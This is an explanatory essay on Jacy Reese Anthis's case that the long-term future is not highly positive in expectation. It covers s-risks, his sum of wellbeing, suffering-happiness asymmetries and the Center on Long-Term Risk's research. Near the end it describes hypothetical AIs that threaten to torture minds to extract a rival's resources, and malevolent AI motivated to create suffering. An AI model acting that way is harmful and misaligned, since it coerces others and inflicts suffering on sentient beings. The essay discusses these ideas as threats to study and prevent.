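# Jacy Reese Anthis on suffering risks and the quality of the long-term future

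## Population risks, quality risks and suffering risks

Jacy Reese Anthis is a social scientist and a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people come to care about beings unlike themselves, from farmed animals to artificial minds. He has repeatedly asked whether the result will be good if humanity survives and spreads through space. His audience is mostly longtermists, who hold that the long-run effects of present choices matter enormously, perhaps more than anything else. Many of them belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to help others as much as possible. Longtermists have mostly put survival first, but Anthis would put more of the effort into making future lives worth living.

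The case for survival starts from the number of people who could live in the future. In his 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste", the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that humanity could sustain about 10³⁸ people if it settled the Virgo Supercluster, the concentration of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. About 8 billion people are alive now. At that scale, even a tiny reduction in the odds of extinction looks valuable. Cutting the risk by one part in a billion billion would add 10²⁰ people in expectation, some twelve billion times the present population. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who want the greatest total wellbeing, should prioritize reducing existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential.

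The number may even be too low. Anthis and Paez (2021) point out in *Moral circle expansion* that the same energy could run many more minds if they were simpler than human ones. If simple minds can be sentient, meaning able to have good and bad experiences, more individuals could exist.

This reasoning shows that survival is good only if two assumptions hold. The first is that creating a happy person is good in roughly the way that helping an existing person is, which Anthis accepts but philosophers dispute. The second is that the 10³⁸ lives would be good on balance. If the average life were bad, multiplying it by 10³⁸ would make survival a disaster on the same scale.

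In *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk*, Anthis (2018) called the belief in a very good future "a tragically unexamined assumption". That is a little strong, because Nick Beckstead had raised the question in his 2013 dissertation, which helped to found longtermism. Beckstead leaned towards a positive answer but thought the question open, and he raised it only in passing rather than examining it. In 2022, Anthis guessed that over 90% of the longtermist effective altruists with whom he had discussed the question had never considered it before. One reader replied that perhaps 70% of the AI-risk researchers he talked to were at least somewhat aware of it. Both figures are impressions from conversations, so they are weak evidence.

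Anthis assumed the future would be good until 2014, when he was a neuroscience student at the University of Texas. He then reviewed the evidence and turned to moral circle expansion, the effort to get a community to give more moral consideration to beings that it has not given full consideration. After working as a researcher at Animal Charity Evaluators, he launched the Sentience Institute with Kelly Witwicki in 2017, with $60,000 from the Effective Altruism Foundation. The institute first worked on farmed animals. In an interview, Into AI Safety's *Thinking Through "Digital Minds" w/ Jacy Reese-Anthis*, he said he moved to artificial intelligence after his 2018 book, *The End of Animal Farming*, came out, partly because he expects most minds in the far future to be digital. Stanford University lists him as a visiting scholar at its Institute for Human-Centered AI and a doctoral candidate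 at the University of Chicago, and his August and September 2026 papers give both universities as affiliations. The September paper adds Google DeepMind, which his website lists among the companies he has previously done research for.

His current work is mostly empirical. For the August paper, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, combined 57 interviews with AI professionals and millions of news articles and social media posts to study how people make sense of AI. He makes his argument about the long-term future in three older texts. The 2018 essay introduced the split between population risks and quality risks and put the expected value of the far future close to zero, on grounds that Anthis described as mostly intuitions. The 2021 paper, written with the philosopher Eze Paez and peer-reviewed for the journal *Futures*, formally defined moral circle expansion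 and raised the worry about the far future. In a 2022 essay, he set out the arguments on both sides, gave each a rough numerical weight, and used a sum to define the two kinds of risk.

### The value of a future as a sum

The sum has two ingredients: which individuals exist at each time, and how good or bad existence is for each of them at that time. Anthis adds up the quality across all individuals and all times. In symbols:

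V = Σₜ Σᵢ q(i, t)

V is the moral value of the whole future. The outer sum runs over all times t, the inner sum runs over every individual i alive at t, and q(i, t) is the quality of i's existence at t. q is positive when existing is good for the individual, negative when it is bad, and zero when it is neither. Anthis does not say what q has to measure, so the formula can be used by readers who care only about happiness and suffering as well as by those who think that knowledge or freedom is good in itself.

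In a toy future with two periods and ten individuals alive in each, all with a quality of +5, the value V is 2 × 10 × 5 = 100. The table shows how V changes when there are fewer individuals and when their lives get worse.

| Future | Alive in period 1 | Alive in period 2 | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 at +5 | 10 at +5 | 100 |
| Half the people missing | 5 at +5 | 5 at +5 | 50 |
| Extinction after period 1 | 10 at +5 | nobody | 50 |
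| Extinction at the outset | nobody | nobody | 0 |
| Lives barely worth living | 10 at +1 | 10 at +1 | 20 |
| Bad lives | 10 at −5 | 10 at −5 | −100 |
| Good lives for ten, slightly bad lives for many | 10 at +5, 100 at −1 | 10 at +5, 100 at −1 | −100 |

Removing people from the starting case can bring V down to zero and no further. Making lives worse can push it well below zero.

The last row is closest to what worries Anthis. The original ten live as well as before and the population is eleven times larger, yet V is as low as if all ten had led bad lives. The other hundred might be like the simple computer minds in his 2018 essay, which mine asteroids or do other work for more powerful beings who have little reason to notice that anything is wrong.

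Whether extinction is a loss also depends on the sign of q. If the population in the last row died out after the first period, V would improve from −100 to −50. Anthis accepts that if the far future is very bad, then reducing extinction risk is "actively very harmful". He does not think the far future is that bad, but a value near zero would still weaken the case for survival.

The sum covers all moral patients, beings whose lives can go well or badly in a way that matters morally, and the formula does not restrict these to humans. By the estimates that Anthis and Paez use, the Earth now holds about 8 billion people, over 100 billion domestic animals, perhaps trillions of wild birds and mammals, and more than a quintillion (10¹⁸) insects and other tiny animals. If the tiny animals count as moral patients, humans are fewer than one in a hundred million of the individuals in today's sum. However,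 each insect may add very little to the total, since its q may be very close to zero.

The table's zero for extinction is a simplification for the same reason. Wild animals could outlive humanity, and aliens may exist. An AI that displaced humans might also create large numbers of sentient beings, a possibility that Anthis mentioned in 2018 but set aside because it would have made the essay far more complicated. Human extinction therefore doesn't imply that V is zero, although people who argue for survival often assume it does.

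V describes a single future, and nobody knows which future will come. A decision should therefore depend on the expected value of human expansion, which is the average value of the futures in which humanity survives and settles space, weighted by their probability. This can be negative even when things will probably go well. For example, a 90% chance of a future worth 100 and a 10% chance of one worth −1,000 give an expected value of −10.

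### Which of these risks are existential

A population risk is a risk to how many morally relevant individuals will exist in the long-term future, and extinction is the extreme case. Anthis adds the condition that their lives must be sufficiently positive, since otherwise their absence is no loss. A quality risk is a risk to how good or bad future individuals' lives will be.

Bostrom's 2002 definition of "existential risk" covers any outcome that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life "or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". That potential could be curtailed without anyone dying, but people often use the term to mean only extinction risk. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) gives the example of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which at the time described its subject as "human extinction-level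 risks".

A quality risk can also be existential. Anthis's examples are futures in which everyone's quality drops from positive to zero or negative. In the toy case, a fall from +5 to 0 loses 100 units of value, as much as extinction at the outset, and a fall to −5 loses twice as much. Anyone who fears extinction because of the value it would destroy has the same reason to fear these futures.

Smaller losses are harder to classify. Anthis says it would not be existential for a tenth of the future population to drop from very good lives to barely good ones, or for a quarter to drop from barely good lives to barely bad ones. He says the same, more hesitantly, about a permanent halving of the population. That is odd, because the halving would destroy half of all the value there could have been. He concedes that there is no agreed cutoff and suggests treating these losses as a spectrum, which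 seems right. The formula measures how much value is lost, but it doesn't set the point at which a loss becomes existential.

### Suffering risks

The worst quality risks involve suffering on an astronomical scale and are usually called suffering risks, or s-risks. In 2022, Anthis defined them as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts", a definition from David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, who wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2016 article. By "significant" they mean relative to the expected future suffering that present action could influence. Without that condition, a vast amount of suffering that no one could influence would make every preventable catastrophe look trivial.

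In 2018 Anthis had used a different threshold, requiring an s-risk to involve suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". The same phrase appears in a talk by Max Daniel of the Foundational Research Institute, later renamed the Center on Long-Term Risk. In *S-risks*, Daniel (2017) compared the severity of s-risks to that of factory farming, but with far more victims.

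The choice of baseline can change whether a future counts as an s-risk. Suppose that 10³⁸ people exist and one in a trillion of them suffers terribly. That is 10²⁶ victims, a hundred million times the quintillion tiny animals alive today, so this otherwise excellent civilisation would plausibly count as a realised s-risk on the 2018 wording. On the 2016 wording it might not, if we expected much more suffering than that anyway. The 2018 test is easier to picture, but it could count almost any settled galaxy with a few problems as an s-risk.

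Some s-risks may not be existential risks, though the literature sometimes suggests that all of them are. Anthis and Paez describe s-risks as existential risks that bring suffering instead of annihilation. Daniel also introduced them as a subclass of existential risk, but added that if a quarter of the universe were full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness, some people would say that humanity had reached its potential. Althaus and Gloor give a starker example, an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy ones, which they call an s-risk but not an existential risk. Their classification is right if happiness and suffering can be added together. There are ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one, so V stays positive as long as each unhappy being is less than ten billion times as badly off as a happy being is well off.

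The same case shows that number and quality are less separate than the labels suggest. The event adds 10²⁵ individuals without making anyone who already existed worse off. It counts as a quality risk only if "quality" covers the lives of everyone who ends up existing, including those the event creates. Anthis seems to intend this, since he defines quality risks over individuals who "may exist". His 2022 scheme covers the case because it classes s-risks as quality risks without requiring them to be existential, while the 2021 description does not cover it.

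An s-risk can arise without anyone intending harm. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* sorts s-risks by cause. Incidental ones are side effects of pursuing some large-scale goal, agential ones come from intentional harm by powerful beings, and natural ones come from processes that involve no agent. Daniel thought evil intent accounts for only a tiny part of the danger. In one of his examples, the first sentient AIs have no way to communicate, and their makers cause huge numbers of them to suffer without noticing. In another, an AI with an unrelated goal runs sentient worker programs and uses pain to steer them, as a burn teaches a child to keep away from the stove.

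## Anthis's case that the future is not highly positive in expectation

People who expect a very good future usually argue from past progress. Violence, oppression, disease and poverty have all declined since the Enlightenment, as the psychologist Steven Pinker has argued, and people's stated values have improved along with their behaviour. Nobody fully understands why, but optimists can count that in their favour, because when we don't know what causes a trend, the trend itself may be the best guide to the future.

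They also argue that technology gives people more control over the world and that people want good things more often than bad ones, so an advanced civilisation should contain more of what is good. They expect cooperation to help too, because even selfish agents gain by working together. That incentive led to villages, nations and international trade, and digital minds or aliens may share it.

Anthis set out all of these arguments in his 2022 essay and gave them some weight, but he thinks each has a weakness. The progress has mostly benefited humans, and factory farming arose during the same period. Even for humans, the gains in happiness are less clear than the gains in wealth. Americans' reported happiness has barely changed since 1972, apart from a dip during the Covid-19 pandemic. Some moral progress also had economic benefits, since extending human rights enlarged the labour supply, but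 that incentive doesn't protect beings whose freedom benefits no one else.

### Ben West's efficiency argument

Factory farming is a problem for optimists about the future because better technology made it worse. In *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good*, Ben West (2017) tried to explain why it might be an exception. West, an effective altruist, had expected a bad future until a friend persuaded him otherwise in late 2014.

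West had been worried about the roughly ten billion land animals that Americans kill for food each year, in a country of about 320 million people. Chickens once had to go outdoors to get enough vitamin D. After scientists learned to make vitamins, farmers could keep the birds inside for life, and antibiotics let them pack the birds closer together. If progress had effects like these, further progress looked bad.

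His friend replied that people are lazy, not evil. They want cheap, tasty food, and the cheapest way to make it currently happens to be cruel. If so, suffering will last only where it saves people effort, and the most efficient solutions don't seem to require suffering. Cultured meat has no experiences, trucks replaced horses and mules, and robots could harvest cocoa instead of slaves. People will also pay a little extra to avoid cruelty. Some shoppers seek out slave-free chocolate, but no comparable group seeks out chocolate made by slaves. West concluded that as avoiding cruelty gets cheaper, net suffering should fall and the future should be good.

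The last step doesn't follow, because suffering could keep falling and still level off at a point where the world is bad overall. When a reader asked about this, West said he had assumed that steady improvement would eventually make the world good overall, perhaps after a very long time. A galaxy full of unconscious machinery would have about zero value because, as another reader pointed out, efficient solutions that remove suffering by removing consciousness also remove happiness.

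The claim that efficient solutions don't need suffering is also weaker than the examples suggest. The easiest way to role-play a historical character realistically might be to simulate a world full of conscious people. Learning might also require something like suffering, though West doubted it. He did not present the argument as a decisive reply to worries about s-risks.

Anthis accepts much of this. In 2018 he wrote that there is a strong tendency towards efficiency, and he doesn't expect the farming of biological animals to continue into the far future, because animals are an inefficient way of making meat. He worries about similar but more efficient systems. He also thinks that people get more satisfaction from power over sentient beings than from power over a barren landscape. If the powerful partly want to rule over sentient beings, unconscious robots won't fully satisfy them.

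### Minds that can suffer but have no power

Anthis begins by observing that stronger beings have always used weaker ones. Predators did so long before humans existed, and he sees little reason for it to stop. Powerful beings in the far future might use large numbers of weaker minds as labourers in distant parts of the galaxy, as subjects in scientific experiments, or for recreation such as safaris and war games. He also lists religion, revenge, sadism and threats against rivals as possible reasons for using them.

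Because a mind can be useful without being miserable, Anthis also has to argue that suffering itself may be useful. Punishment might motivate a sentient workforce more strongly than reward, as it seems to have done in the evolution of animals. An audience that wants to see good triumph over evil needs some evil to watch, and it might tell itself that the simulated victims feel nothing. The argument about punishment is the weaker of the two. Anthis admits that punishment's stronger effect on animals could be an accident of evolution, and that digital minds might be as eager for reward as we are to avoid pain.

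Anthis thinks these minds may have no one to object on their behalf. He expects the powerful to care about beings that are to them what elephants and chimpanzees are to us, and he agrees with the optimists that the moral circle has grown and will probably keep growing. But a program that mines asteroids has no face and can't cry out in pain, and he thinks there is a "significant" chance that the circle never includes every sentient being. When pressed for a number, he said 5–30%, but added that he was not prepared to justify it.

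The minds might not be able to object either. A worker who can quit, bargain or vote has some protection even from people who don't care about him. In 2022 Anthis wrote that the ability to suffer and power might either converge or diverge. They might converge if suffering turns out to be useless in a worker, because builders could then leave it out, and most of the beings who can still suffer would be able to look after themselves. They might diverge because sentient minds are cheap to make and their makers control them from the first moment. Such minds would gain little from cooperation, since they have nothing to trade that their owners don't already have. A mind that runs inside a larger mind is even worse off, because it could only campaign for better treatment through the mind that contains it.

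This is the best part of his case. It explains why progress among humans might not extend to other minds, even if nobody is especially cruel. But it describes only how things could go wrong, without establishing how often they would.

The 5–30% guess isn't enough by itself to bring the expected value of human expansion down to zero. Suppose, in Anthis's favor, that every future in which the moral circle stays too small is bad overall and every other future is good. If the bad futures are as bad as the good ones are good, a 30% chance of a bad future leaves the expected value at 40% of the value of a good future (0.7 − 0.3), and a 5% chance leaves it at 90% (0.95 − 0.05). To cancel the good futures, the bad ones would have to be 2.3 times as bad as the good ones are good at 30% (0.7 ÷ 0.3), and 19 times as bad at 5% (0.95 ÷ 0.05).

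Anthis would probably accept ratios like these. He says his pessimism comes largely from the size of bad but unlikely outcomes, and he believes that a given amount of energy can produce far more suffering than happiness. His conclusion depends heavily on that belief, so someone who agrees with everything he says about weak minds but thinks happiness is as easy to produce as suffering should still expect a fairly good future.

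When Anthis described the far future as "close to zero" in 2018, he meant on a scale from universe-wide dystopia to universe-wide utopia. A future close to zero on this scale could still matter far more than everything that has happened so far. For example, a future one per cent of the way from zero to a utopia of 10³⁸ people would be worth as much as 10³⁶ excellent lives.

### Adding up the arguments

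In 2022 Anthis tried to weigh the arguments more systematically. He listed 23: six for a positive expected value, six for a negative one, and eleven that could go either way. Many come in opposed pairs, such as historical progress and historical harms. Factory farming is evidence for both arguments in the pair about intent. Nobody set out to make animals suffer, which suggests that people mean well, but people could end the practice and choose not to.

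The eleven open arguments include whether suffering outweighs happiness or is easier to produce, what would happen to the universe without us, and where to put the zero point between good and bad. An AI might fill the universe with minds whose lives contain a little dull pleasure and a little boredom, and whether that counts as good or bad depends on where the zero point is.

Anthis gave each argument a weight based on intuition, positive if it supported a good future and negative if it supported a bad one. The weights added up to −7. He also tried treating the weights as exponents of two, on the theory that such arguments tend to differ by factors of two, so a weight of 1 counts as 2 and a weight of 10 counts as 1,024. This gave a mean of −410. Both results are negative, but their sizes can't be compared because −7 is a total and −410 is an average.

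Both came out negative for Anthis, but the method of adding can flip the answer. These invented cases show how:

| Weights | Plain sum | Powers of two |
|---|---|---|
| One argument at +6, three at −4 | 6 − 12 = −6 | 64 − 48 = +16 |
| One argument at −8 | −8 | −256 |
| The same evidence split into −6 and −2 | −8 | −64 − 4 = −68 |

In the plain sum, three moderate arguments outweigh one strong one, but with powers of two the strong one wins because each extra point doubles its force. The result then also depends on how finely the evidence is divided, since the same −8 loses almost three quarters of its force when split across two rows. Anthis noted that dividing the arguments differently would not change his plain sum but could change the logarithmic total.

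Anthis combined his own weights and other people's in various ways. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40%, weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. These percentages describe how often the calculations gave each kind of result, and several calculations used the same guesses, so the results don't imply a 70% chance that the future is bad.

One commenter put new weights into the spreadsheet and got a fairly optimistic total, especially with powers of two. The commenter gave less weight to both historical progress and historical harms, thinking the future would differ greatly from the past. The commenter also argued that historical harms happened largely because the victims had no power, so scoring both "historical harms" and the gap between suffering and power mostly counts the same thing twice. Cooperation, in the commenter's view, deserved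 more weight because altruists could trade with others to reduce suffering.

Anthis replied that he had split the evidence between rows to avoid this. If a war counts for −8 overall, and three quarters of that belongs under historical harms and one quarter under harmful intentions, he enters −6 in the first row and −2 in the second. This works for the plain sum but not for powers of two, as the table shows, and the commenter thought powers of two were more relevant. Anthis also doubted that powerlessness explained most historical harms, because a wider moral circle or better cooperation could have prevented many of them too.

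They also disagreed about the nature of digital minds. Anthis gave it a negative weight, partly because others could copy these minds, break into them or nest them inside larger minds. The commenter answered that copying and nesting just create more minds, which is bad only if those minds would have bad lives anyway. That seems right, but Anthis then made a better point. People may neglect digital minds because they are so different, and understanding them might not help, since we exploit animals despite good evidence that they are conscious. The commenter then accepted a mildly negative weight.

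Anthis reports that the average of his own and other people's estimates was moderately negative, and that estimates at one effective altruism meetup averaged around −10. He still concluded only that the expected value is "not highly positive" or "close to zero", partly because the estimates flip so easily between negative and positive.

He was right to stop there, and the scores may not support even that much, because they have no unit. A weight of −4 might mean that an argument makes a bad future more likely, or that it makes a bad future worse. Calculating an expected value requires multiplying the probability by the badness, and the spreadsheet never does this, so −7 is not an estimate of what the future is worth. The finding that totals are almost never highly positive also comes from a small group of people filling in Anthis's list of arguments. The exercise was useful for showing two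 people which rows they disagreed about, and one of them changed a number as a result. Anthis wanted to survey 5 to 30 people who had read the arguments and ask them for ranges of probabilities instead of single scores.

### Newer evidence about digital minds

Anthis does not appear to have published a new estimate since 2022. He said then that more armchair argument was unlikely to change his view much, and that he expected to learn more from research on cooperation, moral circle expansion and digital minds, and from studies of concrete scenarios.

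Caviola and Saad (2025) now provide some evidence of that kind in *Futures with Digital Minds*. They asked 67 people, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters, about computer systems capable of subjective experience. This is narrower than the usual sense of "digital mind", which leaves open whether the mind is sentient. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that such systems are possible in principle and a 73% chance that someone will eventually create one. The median estimate for creation was 20% by 2030 and 65% by 2100.

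Other answers fit Anthis's picture fairly well. For these questions, Caviola and Saad told respondents to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system built by 2040. The median respondent expected that, within five years of its creation, digital minds would have as much combined capacity for welfare as a billion humans. The median guess was that only 10% of them would have the job of talking to people in a human-like way, so most would lack the social cues that win sympathy. Respondents also expected the public to underestimate how much these minds could feel.

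Even so, they leaned slightly towards a good outcome. They rated the expected combined welfare of all digital minds ten years after the first at a median of 5 and a mean of 4.4, on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (strongly positive). About 20% expected it to be negative. Optimists thought that designers might build minds to be happy, that happier minds might work better, and that digital minds might be able to edit out their own bad experiences. Pessimists expected companies to optimise for usefulness and ignore welfare, and some feared that training would hurt.

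This is mild evidence against a gloomy view of the first decade. It is much weaker evidence about the far future, and it leaves out the minds that worry Anthis most. Caviola and Saad asked only about minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare, to avoid disputes about huge populations of minds that each feel very little. A seven-point scale also can't distinguish a bad outcome from an astronomically bad one. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that the sample probably contains too many people who already think digital minds are likely or important.

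Anthis has been cautious about attributing sentience to today's AI systems. In 2026 the biologist Richard Dawkins declared that Anthropic's chatbot Claude was conscious. The Digital Minds Newsletter, in its June round-up of the debate, quoted Anthis's response that there is "a staggering gulf" between how brains evolved and how developers build AI systems. That difference is a reason to doubt that a chatbot feels what its words suggest, but it doesn't rule out sentience in later systems, least of all in a detailed simulation of a brain, so he can still expect most minds in the far future to be digital.

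The gulf somewhat weakens his 2018 argument, though. If AI systems come from such a different process, evolution's use of pain as a powerful motivator in animals is little evidence that pain will motivate AI systems the same way. The gulf also makes their suffering harder to recognise if they do suffer, and he expects people to neglect them when their suffering is hard to recognise.

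## Asymmetries between suffering and happiness, and the Center on Long-Term Risk

Much of Anthis's pessimism comes from his belief that the same resources can produce more suffering than happiness. This is a factual claim, separate from moral claims such as that suffering matters more than happiness or that nobody has a duty to create happy people. In 2022 Anthis distinguished four possible asymmetries, and he relies only on the factual ones.

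| Asymmetry | Claim | Anthis's view |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | A unit of suffering counts for more than a unit of happiness | Rejects it and weighs the two equally |
| Empirical | Suffering is more common, more intense or cheaper to produce | Accepts it |
| Complexity | Bad states are simpler than good ones, so they arise more easily | Appears to accept it |
| Procreation | Creating a bad life is wrong, but nobody is required to create a good one | Rejects it and holds the total view |

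On the total view, a future is better the more wellbeing it contains, whether in existing people or in people we create. Anthis notes that either of the moral asymmetries, in a strong enough form, would arguably outweigh every other argument about the future. For example, if creating happy people has no value, the prospect of a galaxy full of them gives humanity no reason to survive. Anthis doesn't rely on either asymmetry, so his case depends on empirical claims.

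### A hundred joules of suffering

Hedonium is hypothetical matter arranged to produce the most happiness per unit of resources, and dolorium is the same for suffering. The EA Forum's *Hedonium* entry traces both terms to a 2012 essay by the researcher Carl Shulman. In 2018 Anthis wrote that the dolorium someone could make with 100 joules is "far larger in absolute moral expected value" than the hedonium they could make with the same energy.

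This is consistent with weighing the two equally. Anthis thinks that one unit of suffering cancels one unit of happiness, but that a joule of energy can produce more units of suffering than of happiness.

He gave no ratio, so the following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose a joule can produce either 1 unit of happiness or 10 units of suffering, and a share h of the energy goes to happiness while the rest goes to suffering. The total per joule is

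h − 10(1 − h) = 11h − 10,

which is positive only if h is more than 10/11, or about 91%. If suffering were only twice as cheap, happiness would need more than two thirds of the energy. If it were a hundred times as cheap, happiness would need more than 99%.

Anthis thinks our descendants are more likely to make hedonium than dolorium. But if suffering counts ten times as much as happiness per unit of energy, even a civilisation that strongly prefers happiness could end up with a total close to zero. If happiness gets 90% of the energy and suffering the rest, the total is slightly negative (0.9 − 1 = −0.1). At 95%, it is clearly positive (0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45).

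### Would designed minds be like animals?

Anthis's evidence comes mostly from animals, including humans. Wild animals seem to suffer much more than they enjoy themselves. When people imagine trading days of intense pleasure for intense pain, the pain tends to seem greater. Punishment seems to motivate animals more strongly than reward.

The obvious reply is that evolution produced these asymmetries. A deadly injury ends an animal's chances of reproducing, while mating once adds only a little, so natural selection would have favored making the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. Someone designing a mind from scratch doesn't have that reason to make pain stronger than pleasure. Anthis himself raised this doubt about punishment.

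Wild animals are especially weak evidence for the claim about joules. Even if their lives are mostly bad, that shows how often suffering occurs in creatures nobody designed to be happy, while hedonium is matter designed only for happiness.

Magnus Vinding defends our judgments about extreme pain in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*. He grants that dying probably reduced our ancestors' fitness more than any single success raised it. But he cites people, including a meditator who reports many kinds of bliss, who have felt unusually intense pleasure and still don't think pleasure can make up for suffering. These reports are weak evidence because they come from a few people who share his conclusion. He argues more convincingly that most of us are far from experiencing the worst possible suffering as well as the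 greatest possible pleasure.

He also argues that competition could keep suffering intense. If severe pain gives a mind an edge over its rivals, as it seems to have done in animals, then future minds may feel it too, whoever designs them. The alternative would be minds that run on "gradients of bliss", moving between more and less happiness without pain. Brian Tomasik, whose essays on suffering Anthis often cites, discusses this alternative in the Reducing Suffering essay *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness*. Tomasik remains "very confused" about whether it is possible, and doubts that our robot descendants would bother to adopt it out of altruism.

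Competition is a good reason to worry, but it supports a different claim, that suffering would become common because it is useful, whether or not it takes little energy to produce. In the example above, competition lowers the share of energy that goes to happiness but doesn't change the 10 to 1 ratio.

The complexity asymmetry might support the ratio itself. Anthis points out that destroying things is generally easier than creating them, and a life can go wrong in many more ways than it can go right. However, random damage to a brain is more likely to leave it unconscious than in torment, so dolorium might need as much careful engineering as hedonium. If pleasure is all that makes a life good, bliss may be no more complicated than agony. The complexity asymmetry is more convincing if a good life also needs knowledge, friendship and freedom, because much more then has to go right.

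### Are pleasure and pain equally energy-efficient?

Shulman's 2012 essay started from the opposite assumption. He expected, "by symmetry", that the best possible pleasure-producing hardware would give as many units of pleasure per joule as the best possible pain-producing hardware would give units of pain. He thought this seemed to fit evidence such as people's choices and the number of neurons involved.

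The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017) replied that nobody has explained what the units are. He compared the question to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, measured in "fearons" and "pridons". One proposal is to count the smallest noticeable differences in pleasure or pain. But it is unclear what that would mean for a fish, let alone for hardware that doesn't exist yet. A machine that produced many such differences also might not strike us as suffering badly.

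Knutsson also pointed out that H and D measure efficiency, so even if H and D were equal, pain could be far more intense than pleasure. The most efficient hedonium might consist of a huge number of very mild pleasures. Both figures also leave out the resources needed to design and build the hardware, which could be lower for pain.

The lack of a natural unit, which Anthis acknowledges, is just as much a problem for his own claim. The simplest solution is to define a unit of suffering as the amount that one unit of happiness makes up for. His claim then means that it would take much more than 100 joules of hedonium to make up for 100 joules of dolorium. This is coherent, but physical measurement alone couldn't test it, because it includes a moral judgment about how much happiness makes up for a given amount of suffering. Anthis concedes that people can restate the empirical asymmetry as a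 conceptual one by choosing different units. If we call whatever a joule produces "one unit", then a ratio of 10 means that each unit of suffering counts for ten of happiness. He is therefore closer to people who give suffering extra weight than his equal units suggest.

There is little evidence for either Shulman's equality or Anthis's large gap. Equality seems a reasonable starting point for minds we know nothing about, though Vinding is right that Shulman assumed it more than he argued for it. But uncertainty doesn't necessarily make equality the best estimate. Someone who thinks ratios of 1 and 10 are equally likely, with the yield of happiness fixed, should expect 5.5 units of suffering for each unit of happiness from the same energy. Happiness would then need about 85% of the energy to balance suffering. Someone who thinks happiness is just as likely as suffering to take less energy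 to produce, however, has no reason to ask for more than half.

### Giving suffering priority

Whether or not any of this is true, people who hold suffering-focused views think preventing suffering has special moral priority, even over creating a great deal of happiness. DiGiovanni describes weaker and stronger versions. In the weaker ones, an act that adds to suffering can be right, but only if it also brings about a much greater amount of good. In the stronger ones, some suffering has lexical priority, which means that happiness counts only when choosing between options that are equal in that suffering.

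Under Anthis's sum of happiness and suffering, a future with 10³⁵ happy beings and 10²⁵ unhappy ones can be very good. But if severe suffering has lexical priority and the unhappy beings suffer severely enough for it to apply, an empty universe would be better than this future.

Vinding argues that an empty universe harms nobody, because no one exists there to miss the happiness, whereas a being in agony urgently needs help. He adds that if happiness can always outweigh suffering, it could be right to torture some beings for the pleasure of enough others. Defenders of that view often reply that such cases are unrealistic. Vinding answers that we face a similar choice whenever we decide whether to prevent extreme suffering or create more happy beings. Some people go further and agree with Epicurus that the greatest pleasure is the absence of pain, so a completely untroubled mind has nothing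 more to gain.

On the other side, many people in terrible circumstances say they would still rather have lived than not. Anthis lists this as possible evidence that hard lives contain more value than we notice. Vinding's essay offers a reply from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who thinks evolution gave us an "existence bias" that makes us cling to life under almost any circumstances. Since both sides can attribute the judgments they dislike to evolution, doing so does little to settle the disagreement.

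### From the Foundational Research Institute to malevolent AI

The Center on Long-Term Risk has done much of the research on s-risks. It is separate from the Center for Reducing Suffering, which published Vinding's essay. The Center on Long-Term Risk was founded in July 2013, when volunteers did all the work, and spent $28,422 in 2014, according to its *Transparency* page. It was then called the Foundational Research Institute, and Gloor's *Our Mission* described its aim as reducing the suffering of sentient beings in the long-term future. In March 2020, after moving to London, the Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) announced its present name and a new focus on building a research community around s-risks. It was a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, which also paid for the launch of the Sentience Institute, until it became an independent charity at the end of 2021.

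The Center on Long-Term Risk states its ethics fairly mildly on its *About us* page, saying that extreme suffering "cannot be easily outweighed by large amounts of happiness". It also commits to value pluralism and to cooperation with people who have other priorities.

DiGiovanni's guide for the center gives examples of three kinds of s-risk. An incidental s-risk might come from a civilisation that simulates evolution in detail or runs enormous computations on minds that suffer. Anthis's neglected asteroid miners would also fall into this category. An agential s-risk might begin when a cruel or vengeful ruler gains control of powerful technology. A natural s-risk might involve suffering like that of wild animals, which a civilisation could stop but doesn't because it has other priorities.

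In 2017 Max Daniel thought evil intent was only a tiny part of the danger, but the center now works mainly on deliberate harm. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* describes the center's main concern as suffering that advanced AI systems create deliberately while in conflict with each other. The center's focus may have shifted because an agent trying to cause suffering could cause far more of it than an indifferent one, rather than because the center now thinks deliberate harm is more likely.

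Conflict is dangerous partly because suffering makes an effective threat. An AI that wants a rival's resources might threaten to create and torture minds that the rival cares about. If the rival gives in, the AI has no need to torture them. But if the rival has committed never to give in, and the AI has committed to carrying out its threats, it tortures them and neither side gains. In 2018 Anthis expected threats of suffering to be more common than promises of happiness because they are more motivating and easier to carry out. He also noted that some social norms favour promises, since promises are better for society.

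Commitments can cause a disaster even when nobody is malicious. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before learning that the other has done the same. The demands add up to 120%, and neither side can back down. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever strategies they began with. For instance, the AIs might keep their demands but agree beforehand to settle any clash by lottery instead of fighting.

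If clashes do less damage, each side has more reason to make high demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists this as one obstacle, along with the problem of choosing which improvement to adopt. Agents that would all benefit from some agreement may still fail to reach one.

As of December 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk's two main research agendas are safe Pareto improvements and preventing malevolent AI, meaning AI "motivated to deliberately create suffering given the opportunity". The latter agenda grew out of broader work on the personas, or characters, that language models adopt. The center's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) announced the narrower focus and said that a lack of staff was holding back the work on bargaining.

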